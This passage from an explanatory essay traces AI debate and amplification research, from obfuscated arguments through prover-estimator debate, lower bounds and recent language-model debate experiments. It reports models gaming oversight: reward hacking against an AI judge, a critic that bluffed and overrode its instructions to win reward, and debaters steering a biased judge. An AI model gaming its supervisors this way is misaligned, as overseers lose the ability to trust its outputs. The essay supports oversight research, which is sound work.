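Both probabilities are human judgements, and the sum runs over the recorded years. People then use the chosen z to make forecasts for the hotter climate. Models imitate these judgements to save labour. Because people and z determine how the forecasts extend to new conditions, nobody has to trust a network's own extrapolation to temperatures outside its training data.

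For a serious question, z would be too long for one person to read, so people would need help to judge it. Debate and amplification were the obvious ways to help them. Learning the prior therefore used debate for a different purpose rather than replacing it, and an obfuscated argument for a bad z could still cause problems.

It is unclear from the dates whether obfuscated arguments prompted the proposal. Christiano published it five months before the post about obfuscated arguments, but Barnes had run into the problem in 2019. She told a reader of the post that debate probably works poorly for knowledge gained by finding patterns in data, and that imitative generalisation was an attempt to fill this gap. The gap would have existed even if debaters could find every flaw in every argument, so Christiano had a reason to work on learning the prior even without obfuscated arguments.

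### Christiano's reason for working on ELK

Christiano left OpenAI in January 2021 and founded ARC later that year. In December, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how to get a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. Xu had taken part in many of OpenAI's debates. This sequence suggests, but does not establish, that he and Christiano moved on because obfuscated arguments had defeated the earlier project.

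Christiano gave a different reason a year later, in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (December 2022). He expected that developers who applied debate or amplification to hard planning problems would end up doing something like learning the prior, searching for hypotheses that a person could understand with AI help. But he thought the best hypotheses would look like opaque predictors, which forecast well for reasons nobody can understand. He wrote that this problem motivated the focus on ELK.

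In the harvest example, the most accurate z might be a few billion numbers and an instruction to run them as a neural network. The developer could reject it and accept worse forecasts from a readable theory, or use it without knowing what the network had learned about soil or pests. Using it would leave the developer with the original problem of finding out what a model has learned.

Opaque predictors and obfuscated arguments cause different problems for debate. A judge can follow any single step of an obfuscated argument, but there are too many steps to search. With an opaque predictor, the judge has no meaningful steps to dispute. Debaters could confirm every multiplication inside the network and still be unable to explain what the numbers meant. Completely solving the problem of obfuscated arguments would therefore not have removed Christiano's reason for working on ELK.

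His explanation is one sentence in a long post written a year after the ELK report, so it is not a full history of the decision, but he made the decision himself. Most likely, obfuscated arguments made learning the prior look more important, and the weakness of learning the prior then led to ELK. If so, the problem with debate contributed to the move only indirectly.

Christiano worried that developers who insisted on hypotheses people could understand might end up with less capable systems, because competitors might then use the more capable, opaque ones unless developers coordinated. He did not claim that debate would be dangerous whenever an opaque predictor was involved.

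Christiano and colleagues at ARC also set an unusually strict standard: they wanted training strategies that work even in the worst case. They objected to relying on extra cameras and sensors to catch a deceptive system, partly because success would be "at best an empirical contingency". By this standard, one plausible case where a method fails is enough reason to look for a different one. Researchers who only want a method that works on many questions can keep using debate after finding such a case.

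### Other causes of the decline

There is less evidence about amplification, since nobody in the 2020 thread answered the reader who asked about its decline. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the problem could affect any method in which models help supervise stronger models. He named amplification and constitutional AI, in which a model criticises its own answers against written principles. His claim is about the limits of these methods and does not explain why researchers stopped working on them.

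Staff moves are a simpler explanation for part of the decline. By the end of 2021, all three people who wrote *AI safety via debate* had left OpenAI: Irving for DeepMind, Amodei for Anthropic and Christiano for ARC. Barnes later turned to testing models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI would have lost most of the people behind its debate programme even if they had solved the problem. Some of them might have stayed if the work had been going better, but it isn't clear from the reasons they published.

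The human experiments were also laborious. Cross-examination requires a saved copy of the debater, so OpenAI's team tried having a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answer for the original debater. The team also tried letting a debater who was surprised by such an answer go back and change earlier moves, which required good faith from both sides. Another person, the question-definer, did not see the debate and answered questions about what the physics problem meant. A language model can be saved and questioned at will, so the team had a reason to prefer machine experiments regardless of its views on obfuscated arguments.

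Ought, a nonprofit that had studied whether people could answer hard questions by splitting them into small, separate tasks, also changed direction and began building Elicit, a research assistant based on language models. This took one of the main groups out of human experiments related to amplification. But Ought kept splitting questions into steps for language models to carry out, so its change is weak evidence that researchers had given up on decomposition.

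Language models became good enough for many other experiments before they were good enough for debate. Anthropic's early attempts at debate struggled because the models did not engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. Irving told Reed that even in 2026, models' accuracy fell after a few turns of adversarial debate, whereas people can debate for hours. A researcher who wanted to run machine-learning experiments in 2021 therefore had good practical reasons to choose another subject.

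Irving and Amodei also disagreed about whether methods like debate would be needed, which Irving recalled discussing with him at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that developers could train a model on good behaviour, scale it up, and expect the good behaviour to carry over to new tasks. Irving was less confident of this, partly because of his later work on Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. Sparrow had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions, but after training on poetry it would write racist poems. Anyone who shared Amodei's view in 2019 had less reason to invest in debate, even before Barnes and Christiano wrote about obfuscated arguments.

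These causes would be enough to explain a decline in work on amplification even if obfuscated arguments had played no part. For OpenAI's human debates, they add to a reason the researchers gave.

### Debate at Anthropic, NYU and Google DeepMind

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic and New York University were pursuing a version of debate that dropped much of OpenAI's structure. Two models argue for two given answers in an ordinary dialogue, with no tree of claims. The judge considers the whole argument instead of ruling on one small dispute, and trains on questions whose answers the experimenters already know. Anthropic's researchers also allowed debates to end undecided to reduce the obfuscated arguments problem, because a judge who does not have to pick a winner need not reward an unclear case.

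Sam Bowman, who drafted the agenda with Tamera Lanham, explained the compromise in a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. He wanted judges to be right whenever they reached a confident decision, and accepted that many debates would end without one. A judge might find one debater clearer and more cooperative but still answer 50–50 because that debater had not made a complete case. Because judges can make mistakes when checking whether an argument is complete, Bowman also kept an opponent to criticise each claim.

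Bowman accepted that this method cannot answer a question if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any human judge. One example is a proof that requires listing exponentially many cases. He noted that the original debate proposal had aimed at such questions, and said that researchers still had to solve open theoretical problems before they could carry it out.

The Anthropic and NYU agenda therefore kept debate but gave up the hope based on the PSPACE theorem. Leaving a debate undecided loses some completeness to protect soundness, and it helps only if the judge notices that something is missing.

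Work on debate also continued at Google DeepMind. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving mentions leading OpenAI's Reflection Team and DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team. DeepMind researchers published a theoretical paper on debate in 2023 and experiments with language models in 2024. They could run these experiments without a solution to the obfuscated arguments problem, because they could start with questions that have short arguments.

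By 2026, Irving described the alignment plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as a mixture of character training, monitoring and some version of scalable oversight. Scalable oversight covers methods, including debate and amplification, meant to keep supervision reliable as models grow stronger. He also said the companies were doing hardly any theory. They still aimed to use models to supervise models, but most of the effort to prove when this works was happening elsewhere.

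### The UK institute's return to complexity theory

Much of that effort moved to the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Irving decided in December 2023 to join it and started the following April. He recalled in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he had expected to set aside technical safety research and advise on policy, because he thought most of the research he cared about belonged inside AI companies. He later called this "a bad take" and concluded that independent researchers had far more to contribute than he had assumed.

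In its May 2025 alignment agenda, UK AISI planned to conduct and fund theoretical research, including complexity theory. It wanted better asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training method makes unsafe behaviour sufficiently rare if developers use enough training and data. Its worked example was a safety case (a structured argument that a particular system is safe) based on debate. The alignment team described its "initial focus" as using scalable oversight to train honest systems.

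The team worked on the obfuscated arguments problem, which had stopped OpenAI's debate experiments. In June 2025, Brown-Cohen and his coauthors proposed a protocol that, under certain stability assumptions, lets an honest debater win with about as much computation as the opponent. They took an approach that Barnes and Christiano had described in 2020 but had not pursued themselves, which was to find a restricted class of arguments that debate can handle.

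The institute also began paying other researchers to work on such questions. In July 2025 it launched a fund of more than £15 million (UK AISI, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). The Alignment Project's *Computational Complexity Theory* invites applicants to look for both formal guarantees and impossibility results for scalable oversight, so a researcher could receive a grant for finding another obstacle like obfuscated arguments.

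The fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions and shortlisted 101 of them. The fund awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries and planned a second round.

OpenAI, where the debate programme had begun, contributed £5.6 million to an independent alignment research fund. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports the company's view that funders should back some work that would still be useful if today's leading methods fail on larger systems. The fund's support for complexity theory shows that the field had regained a place in a large alignment programme. However, the fund also covers economics, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography,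 so we can't tell from its total how much went to complexity theory, let alone debate.

### Resolution and the position in 2026

Irving left the institute in 2026 to move back to the United States for family reasons, but stayed on as an adviser. He founded a nonprofit called Resolution with colleagues from the institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks learn. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported Resolution's launch in June under its first name, Sequent. The founders aim to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and to raise $100–150 million initially.

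Resolution lists complexity theory and experiments on amplification and debate together under scalable oversight, one of several areas it hopes to cover. Amplification is thus named in a research plan again, though as one item in a large portfolio. The founders acknowledge every approach in the portfolio could fail. They hope researchers in different areas can fill gaps in one another's methods.

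One such gap comes from the 2018 theorem's assumption of optimal play. The founders write that debate is useless if its safe equilibria exist but practical training cannot reach them. They want to use learning theory and game theory to find out which equilibria training reaches. They also plan to use AI systems to automate much of the research, since proofs let them check some of the results.

Debate research also continued outside Resolution, and in July 2026 researchers published new results from training models on debate games. But Irving told 80,000 Hours that there was still no good solution to the obfuscated arguments problem. He expected that researchers would have a good chance of running into it if they pushed debate, amplification or similar methods beyond what people can reliably supervise.

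## Have newer debate protocols solved the obfuscated arguments problem?

By the time Irving gave this assessment, he had helped design two debate protocols for debaters with limited computing power. Both come with proofs that an honest debater can win without vastly more computation than a dishonest one. But the proofs apply only when the honest debater has certain kinds of argument, and Barnes maintains that these don't include her original examples.

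### Doubly-efficient debate

In the 2018 theorem, the honest debater may need exponential time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) tried to remove this requirement in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They wanted the honest debater to need little more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements to stay the same however large the problem was.

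Human judgement is modelled as an oracle, a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in one step. The debaters can predict many of its answers because they learned about human judgement in training. Only the questions the judge puts to a real person count as human effort.

Suppose a model has drafted a long contract and claims it is sound. Alice writes out a complete check of the contract, including her prediction of what a lawyer would say about each passage. Bob points to one step he says is wrong. The judge looks only at that step, consults a lawyer at most once, and awards the debate to Alice if the step is right and to Bob otherwise.

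If the full check takes T steps, the honest debater needs at most about T log T steps. A dishonest Alice gains nothing from extra computing power, because every step she writes must be valid on its own, and Bob can find a bad one by redoing the check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the result to questions on which people disagree. In this version, Alice states the probability that a lawyer would approve a passage. If Bob challenges that number, the judge tests it by asking several times. They also verified the main theorem for this case in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs.

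Doubly-efficient debate still requires the honest debater to be able to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The problems it covers are those in NP and MA with human judgement added as an oracle, which is close to the limit Barnes and Christiano had suggested. The protocol saves a great deal of human time on these problems, but it does not restore the hope of trusting arguments too long to write down.

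### Why recursion brings the problem back

A version of a model's argument that people can check may be much longer than the original. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* relates this gap to the extended Church–Turing thesis, the hypothesis that an ordinary computer can simulate any other computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. If the thesis is true, the human-readable version is only polynomially longer than the model's. But if the length grows as the cube, an argument that takes the model 10,000 steps would take a person a trillion.

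Expanding only the disputed steps would avoid most of this work, but it lets Alice obfuscate again by claiming to know answers that neither debater can work out.

One proposal in the 2024 post was to let Bob show that Alice is bluffing. If Alice claims to know that a huge number has no factor in some range, Bob can multiply two large primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product. Bob knows the answer because he picked the primes, but the copy does not.

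This requires problems for which Bob can produce a question together with its answer, and he cannot always do so. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so that finding an input with a given output takes a brute-force search. If the given output is a random string, Bob can choose an input, hash it, and use the result as a question whose answer he already knows. But if the output must always be the same, such as a string of zeros, he would have to do the search himself.

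A reader also objected that the fresh copy could say "I don't know". The reply was that this answer would count against Alice only if the debaters could show that the two questions were equally hard, that nobody had found a useful way to formalise this, and that a different protocol with better properties was coming.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving described prover-estimator debate in June 2025. Bob now only has to say how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw in it.

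1. Alice, the prover, says whether the main claim is true. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the others.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. That subclaim becomes the new main claim, and the steps from 2 onwards repeat until the claim is simple enough for a human judge to decide.

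The scoring is zero-sum and depends on whether Bob's estimates agree from one round to the next. Suppose Bob gave a claim a probability of 30 per cent, but his estimates for its subclaims imply 80 per cent. On average, Alice gains half of that round's stake if she had said 30 per cent was too low, and loses half if she had said it was too high. In the last round, the human judgement replaces Bob's new estimates.

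The stakes grow by a factor r each round. In the 2025 post, r is any number above 2, chosen in advance. The stakes need to grow because an honest Alice may lose small amounts while Bob keeps up a consistent lie, and she has to win them back when he is caught.

### Why a lying prover gains almost nothing

The factoring example shows how Bob can win without finding the flaw. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two large secret primes. Bob runs a fast primality test, sees that the number is composite, and gives her claim a probability of zero. Alice then divides the possible factors into ten ranges, chosen so that the smaller prime is equally likely to be in any of them. For each range, she makes a subclaim that it contains no factor.

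Bob does not know which of the ten subclaims is false, so he replies that exactly one is false and that each has a 90 per cent chance of being true. This means that the ten cannot all be true, which agrees with his original estimate of zero. Alice therefore wins nothing for inconsistency.

Alice must now pick a range and say whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. Suppose for simplicity that the judge can check the range immediately and that the stake is one point. If she says Bob's 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points once in ten, which averages to zero. Saying it is too high also averages to zero. She could do better only if she knew where the factor was, in which case she would have found the flaw in her own argument.

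For the general case, Brown-Cohen and his coauthors proved that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot tell apart from the truth, on average over the questions. Their proof starts with Bob treating every combination of answers as equally likely. If a test based on Alice's strategy can distinguish his estimates from the true answers, the proof adjusts them to reduce the difference. Each adjustment makes measurable progress, so only a limited number are possible. Bob's final strategy consists of these adjustments and requires only a limited number of calls to Alice's strategy.

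Nobody could run this procedure, because every adjustment uses the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The proof shows that a good Bob of moderate size exists and relies on training to find him. The bound on his size contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion, so the theorem is useful only if Alice splits each claim into very few subclaims.

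### Why an honest prover needs a stable argument

If the number really is prime and Alice makes the same argument honestly, Bob can lie by giving her claim a probability of zero and each of the ten subclaims a probability of 90 per cent. His estimates are as consistent as before. He is wrong by 100 percentage points about the main claim but by only 10 about each subclaim. If Alice divides one of the ranges into ten again, he needs to be wrong by only 1 point about each part.

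By the time the debate reaches the judge, Bob's error may be too small for him to lose much. Alice can make up for this only if the stakes grow at least as fast as his errors shrink, which here means tenfold each round. Stability measures how fast the errors can shrink. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are related. In the July 2026 revision of the paper, the stakes grow by a factor of exactly ρ each round.

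An argument is very unstable if it has a hundred steps that must all hold. If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of being false, the chance that the whole argument holds is about 37 per cent. If the errors are related, that chance can be zero. In an obfuscated argument, for example, exactly one of the hundred steps might be false with nobody knowing which, so each step would still be 99 per cent likely to be true.

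A majority vote over many studies behaves differently. The table shows the chance that the conclusion holds when each item beneath it has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong.

| Argument | ρ | Independent errors | Worst possible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps that must all hold | 100 | 37% | 0% |
| Majority of 99 studies, all of them favourable | About 2 | Almost 100% | 98% |
| Majority of 99 studies, 66 favourable | About 4 | Almost 100% | 96% |
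| Majority of 99 studies, 50 favourable | 50 | 73% | 50% |

A majority vote is therefore stable only if the margin is wide. With 50 favourable studies out of 99, one mistake can overturn the result.

Brown-Cohen and Irving report that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support the claims at the bottom of the debate. Their construction uses majority voting, which John von Neumann used to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. But someone has to know that the evidence is independent. Three studies that rely on the same faulty dataset count as a single piece of evidence, and a human judge may not be able to tell that they share it.

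The first preprint defined stability using the conditional probability of each subclaim given the answers to earlier ones, which left an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, fixed it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead, and became coauthors. The theorem now guarantees an honest Alice an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) of the final stake in a debate with d levels of recursion. A dishonest Alice gets at most that amount multiplied by the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error that Bob can reduce by using more computation.

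With five levels, the guaranteed payoff is only 1/4,096 of the final stake when ρ = 4, and one trillionth when ρ = 100. Developers could set ρ high enough to admit arguments in which every step matters, but seeing a useful difference would then take about as many debates as searching the whole argument.

### Other requirements

Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim that might come up in her argument, a condition Brown-Cohen and his coauthors call provability. Irving explained in the comments on the 2025 post why the theorem would be empty without it. Algebraic methods can rewrite almost any problem so that a single mistake shows up in very many places. This makes the argument stable, but both debaters may be unable to compute what belongs in those places.

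The two debaters need similar abilities as well. A commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving answered that in the theorem, both debaters have the same set of heuristics, as when they are copies of one model. He said that if Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to handle arguments that Bob cannot defend against. He thought Bob would need access to Alice's reasoning or context to be sure of knowing what she knows. In the factoring example, if Alice had secretly chosen the two primes, she could name the right range every time and collect the reward.

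Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked about a judge with a systematic bias, for example one who rates gloomy claims as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and picks which one to pursue, so she could steer every debate towards the bias. Irving agreed that this was a big issue. Debate is a quicker way to get the verdict that people would reach by examining the entire argument, so it does not help if that verdict is wrong. He was especially concerned about developers using these methods to supervise automated safety research, because people like to believe that new safety schemes will work.

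The guarantee also depends on how the debaters train, because it applies to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then finds his best response. The paper therefore recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. At this equilibrium, Alice answers wrongly on fewer than 5ε of the questions, but only if stability and provability each fail on at most ε/ρ^(d+1) of them. For an error rate below 5 per cent with ρ = 4 and five levels, each condition could fail on only about one question in 410,000. No one is likely to verify that for questions about science or policy, so the theorem is better read as support for the design than as a guarantee of a particular error rate.

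Resolution's founders worry that training may never reach a safe equilibrium, and this worry applies here too. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that learning should be central to the theory of scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a separate concern that debaters who answer honestly and follow the rules may still reveal information they should not through the transcript.

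### The disagreement with Barnes

Brown-Cohen and Irving wrote that their protocol needs stable arguments to be useful but not to be safe. If Alice has no stable argument, she may fail to win with a true answer, but she cannot gain from a false one. They acknowledged that they had not settled whether most questions have stable arguments.

Barnes praised the technical work, especially for stating the problem precisely enough to prove things about it. But she did not think the result should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading.

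Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, asked the reason for this. He suggested that Barnes might already have known that the problem affects only completeness, in which case the paper would still be news to most people who had heard of the problem. Or she might think the proof of a good Bob was too weak to matter in practice. Barnes replied that she had always seen it as a completeness problem and did not think the protocol solved the examples in her 2020 post.

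The two sides don't contradict each other, and Barnes seems to be right about the examples. The honest arguments in her physics debates were long chains in which a few wrong steps could overturn the answer. She pointed out that the stability condition excludes any argument where errors accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. Under the corrected definition, developers could admit such an argument by choosing a large enough ρ, but the protocol would then save little or no work.

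The claim about safety also needs qualifying. A dishonest Alice with an obfuscated argument earns almost nothing, but an honest Alice with an unstable argument may earn nothing either. Training on such questions would neither reward her for lying nor teach her to tell the truth. Developers could detect a general failure because, as Brown-Cohen and his coauthors note, Alice's average payoff would fall below a known threshold, but they could not tell from the average which answers to distrust.

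Even so, prover-estimator debate improves on Barnes and Christiano's protocol. Under their rules, a cautious judge had to reject every long argument that might be obfuscated, including stable ones. In prover-estimator debate, a long, true argument can win if it is stable, and the judge does not have to recognise that it is.

How useful prover-estimator debate is depends on how often stable arguments exist. One possibility in the paper is that important claims fall into two groups. Mathematical claims need every step to be right, but debaters could prove them in Lean. Scientific claims rest on many noisy pieces of evidence, which suits prover-estimator debate. Barnes's debaters argued the iceberg question in a way that fits neither group, because their reasoning was too informal for Lean and depended too much on every step being right.

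Pfau proposed a harder test in which debaters argue about whether a textbook's proof of theorem X uses theorem Y. The debaters can see the proof, but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater can offer a different but correct proof, so the honest debater has to appeal to what a natural proof would look like. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would mean in this case.

### Later protocols and a lower bound

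*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which several of the same researchers co-wrote, replaces Bob's probability estimates with something simpler. Alice breaks a claim into subclaims and states which ones are true. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he is right. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues from there.

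Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support a statistical assumption, and concludes that most do. If most of the papers don't support it, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and finds a false subclaim about a quarter of the time, without knowing anything about the papers. If she claims that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single error would overturn her conclusion, and Bob objects that her argument is too sensitive to errors.

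The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of how many questions an algorithm must ask. It equals the ρ of prover-estimator debate, so the two protocols handle the same class of problems. With d levels of recursion, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If ρ is 4 and each claim splits into 99 subclaims over three levels, he catches it in at least one debate in 64, while a full search would cover 970,299 bottom-level claims. With ten levels the lower bound falls to about one in a million, so deep debates can still take a great many runs to catch a lie, even when they are stable.

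The new protocol has stronger guarantees. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the opponent does, and this holds for every question, not just on average. In the July 2026 revision of the earlier paper, Brown-Cohen and his coauthors wrote that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary. The October paper, which four of the six also worked on, showed that this class of problems doesn't require one.

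Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. If every step of the best available argument has sensitivity ρ, any method of checking it needs on the order of ρ^d questions about what a human would say, even if Bob is honest and can see the complete tree of subclaims. For any checker that asks fewer, there is a set of answers at the bottom of the tree that it will probably never look at and that would reverse the conclusion if they were wrong. So when 100 steps at each level must all hold, changing the rules of debate cannot remove the need to ask that many questions.

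Cryptographers have proposed a different approach that needs a similar condition. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate relies on two equally able models, one of them truthful. They instead use a single untrusted model, which proves its answer to a much weaker verifier. This works if the answer would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it were wrong. In the version that guards only against cheating models with realistic computing power, the number of human judgements the verifier needs is proportional to one over that fraction. If the answer would stay the same with 1 per cent of the judgements wrong, a small multiple of 100 would be enough.

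Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such system can work for every computation that consults a black box. The hard cases are again those where the result depends on every answer being right. Li and colleagues point out that Chen and colleagues' method also needs a complete description of the computation at the start. Debaters, by contrast, can work out how to divide a claim as they go.

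The lower bound leaves two possible ways forward. One is to stop treating human judgement as a black box. However, the classical methods for doing this need the code of whatever is being checked, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could supply code for human judgement. The other is to use what the debaters know. Barnes hopes for a protocol that would detect whether debaters know which part of an argument to attack, and Li and colleagues raise a related open question about how to use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

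## What have experiments with language models shown about debate?

Li and colleagues proved a lower bound for arguments in which many steps must all hold. How much it matters depends on how often models face questions that need such arguments, which theory alone cannot settle. Since 2022, researchers have run many debates between language models and found that a critic often helps a weaker judge, and that debaters often learn to fool the judge. None of these experiments has clearly shown a debater winning with an obfuscated argument.

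The absence of obfuscated arguments in these experiments is weak reassurance, because most of the experiments were unlikely to produce them. The problem that Barnes and Christiano described requires questions with long, fragile honest arguments and no quicker way to check the answer, as well as debaters who gain by winning.

### Debates about a hidden passage

Much of the early work used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. The debaters could read the passage, but the judge could not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer without an opponent. Making the debaters more persuasive improved accuracy further. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) then trained debaters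 by self-play on the same kind of question, which also improved the judge's accuracy.

These judges lacked information, and a debater could supply it with a quotation. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too, and infer that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than checking reasoning. Google DeepMind's 2024 experiments, which included debates without hidden information, had more mixed results.

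### Training against a judge

The larger experiments of 2026 tested debate as a way to train models, which was its original purpose. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which trains a model to produce answers that an AI judge scores highly. RLAIF risks reward hacking, where the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

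The DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed throughout and could solve about 67 per cent of the held-out problems on its own. The trained model started slightly below this level and soon surpassed it.

In the baseline, the judge read a solution and voted eight times on whether its final answer was right. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, who wrote a short critique before the vote and received the remaining share. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the proposer received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In both versions, the researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy. They trained a third version directly on those answers to see how much improvement was possible.

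| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge and the true answers. The gain is only two percentage points, but Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to what happened after accuracy peaked. In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and it accepted steps that the model had not justified. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge stayed about as good as before at telling right answers from wrong ones. This would be useful to developers without an answer key, because they can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training there.

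The team also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The weaker judge benefited more from additional rounds. When the proposer could answer the critique, the weaker judge was nearly as accurate as the stronger judge was with a single critique. The extra round had made no difference for the stronger judge.

Less encouragingly, the critic bluffed and exaggerated as well as pointing out real gaps in solutions. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but training overrode this because objecting brought more reward. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of critiques, the critic won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, that accuracy collapsed in these runs. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the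 judge unless developers restrict them. They limited critiques to at most 150 words, which they admit may leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton are willing to tolerate a dishonest critic to some extent. Developers would use only the proposer's first answer, so the critic's job is to look for flaws as hard as it can. That seems reasonable as long as false objections don't crowd out true ones, but a side experiment suggests that it can be hard to convince the judge of true ones. The team's critic learned to classify solutions accurately when trained on the true answers, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth. Barnes and Christiano had a similar worry about honest debaters, but in this experiment the arguments were not especially long, and the team suspected that the judge was stubborn or noisy.

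Wells and colleagues (2026), whose work Kenton and colleagues describe as concurrent, used a similar design with a Qwen3-30B model and an easier set of competition problems. Accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge's verdicts got worse during training. In early runs, the judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions while the proposer kept improving.

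This can happen because the training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose an effective critic leads the judge to accept only 30 per cent of correct solutions and 10 per cent of wrong ones. The judge is wrong about most correct solutions, but they still receive three times as much reward on average as wrong ones. The proposer can keep learning until the judge no longer accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would not see how close that point was.

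### Selecting the best of many attempts

Training runs are expensive, so the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to study how debaters change under pressure to win. For each of 28 questions, the team sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. Each question took more than 50,000 model calls and cost about $500. A judge then scored the debates.

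The team then imitated training by favouring whatever scored well. Best-of-n selection draws n attempts at random and keeps the one with the highest score. If a solution ranks k-th from the bottom in a pool of N, the chance of selecting it is

(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n

The chance of selecting a given solution is the chance that none of the n draws beats it, minus the chance that all of them are worse. In a pool of 50, the chance of selecting the top solution rises from 2 per cent with one draw to about 18 per cent with ten. The team could apply this selection pressure to the proposer and the critic separately, which is harder to do when training a single model for both roles.

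The questions were programming problems, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and proofs in Lean. In the main runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the debaters and Qwen3.6-35B was the judge. With no critic, selecting the programs the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. Adding a rebuttal further improved accuracy on programs and puzzles but reduced it on the Lean proofs.

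Selecting the best critiques as well made no measurable difference compared with using a critic that had only received instructions. If this held generally, developers could drop the critic's half of the self-play that debate is supposed to rely on. Arcadia Alignment calls the result inconclusive, because its samples were too noisy to detect a small benefit and its proposer may not have been optimized strongly enough to exploit an unimproved critic.

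By contrast, preliminary experiments at DeepMind found that training against a fixed critic gave results similar to or worse than training with no critic. The two findings are compatible if a proposer needs a long training run to learn a fixed critic's weaknesses. Best-of-ten selection would also be a poor way to find a debating tactic that takes practice, because it can only choose among arguments that the model already produces.

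### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied a less adversarial form of debate, in which one model proposes a solution and a critic may agree or disagree with it. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer writes and defends its own solution, and did no training. Their preprint covers five pairs of models and tasks, and a longer post, *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), adds three pairs in mathematics.

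They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If a proposer were right 60.8 per cent of the time, a judge who accepted every solution would also be right 60.8 per cent of the time, but would score only 0.378.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.766 | 0.906 |
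| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
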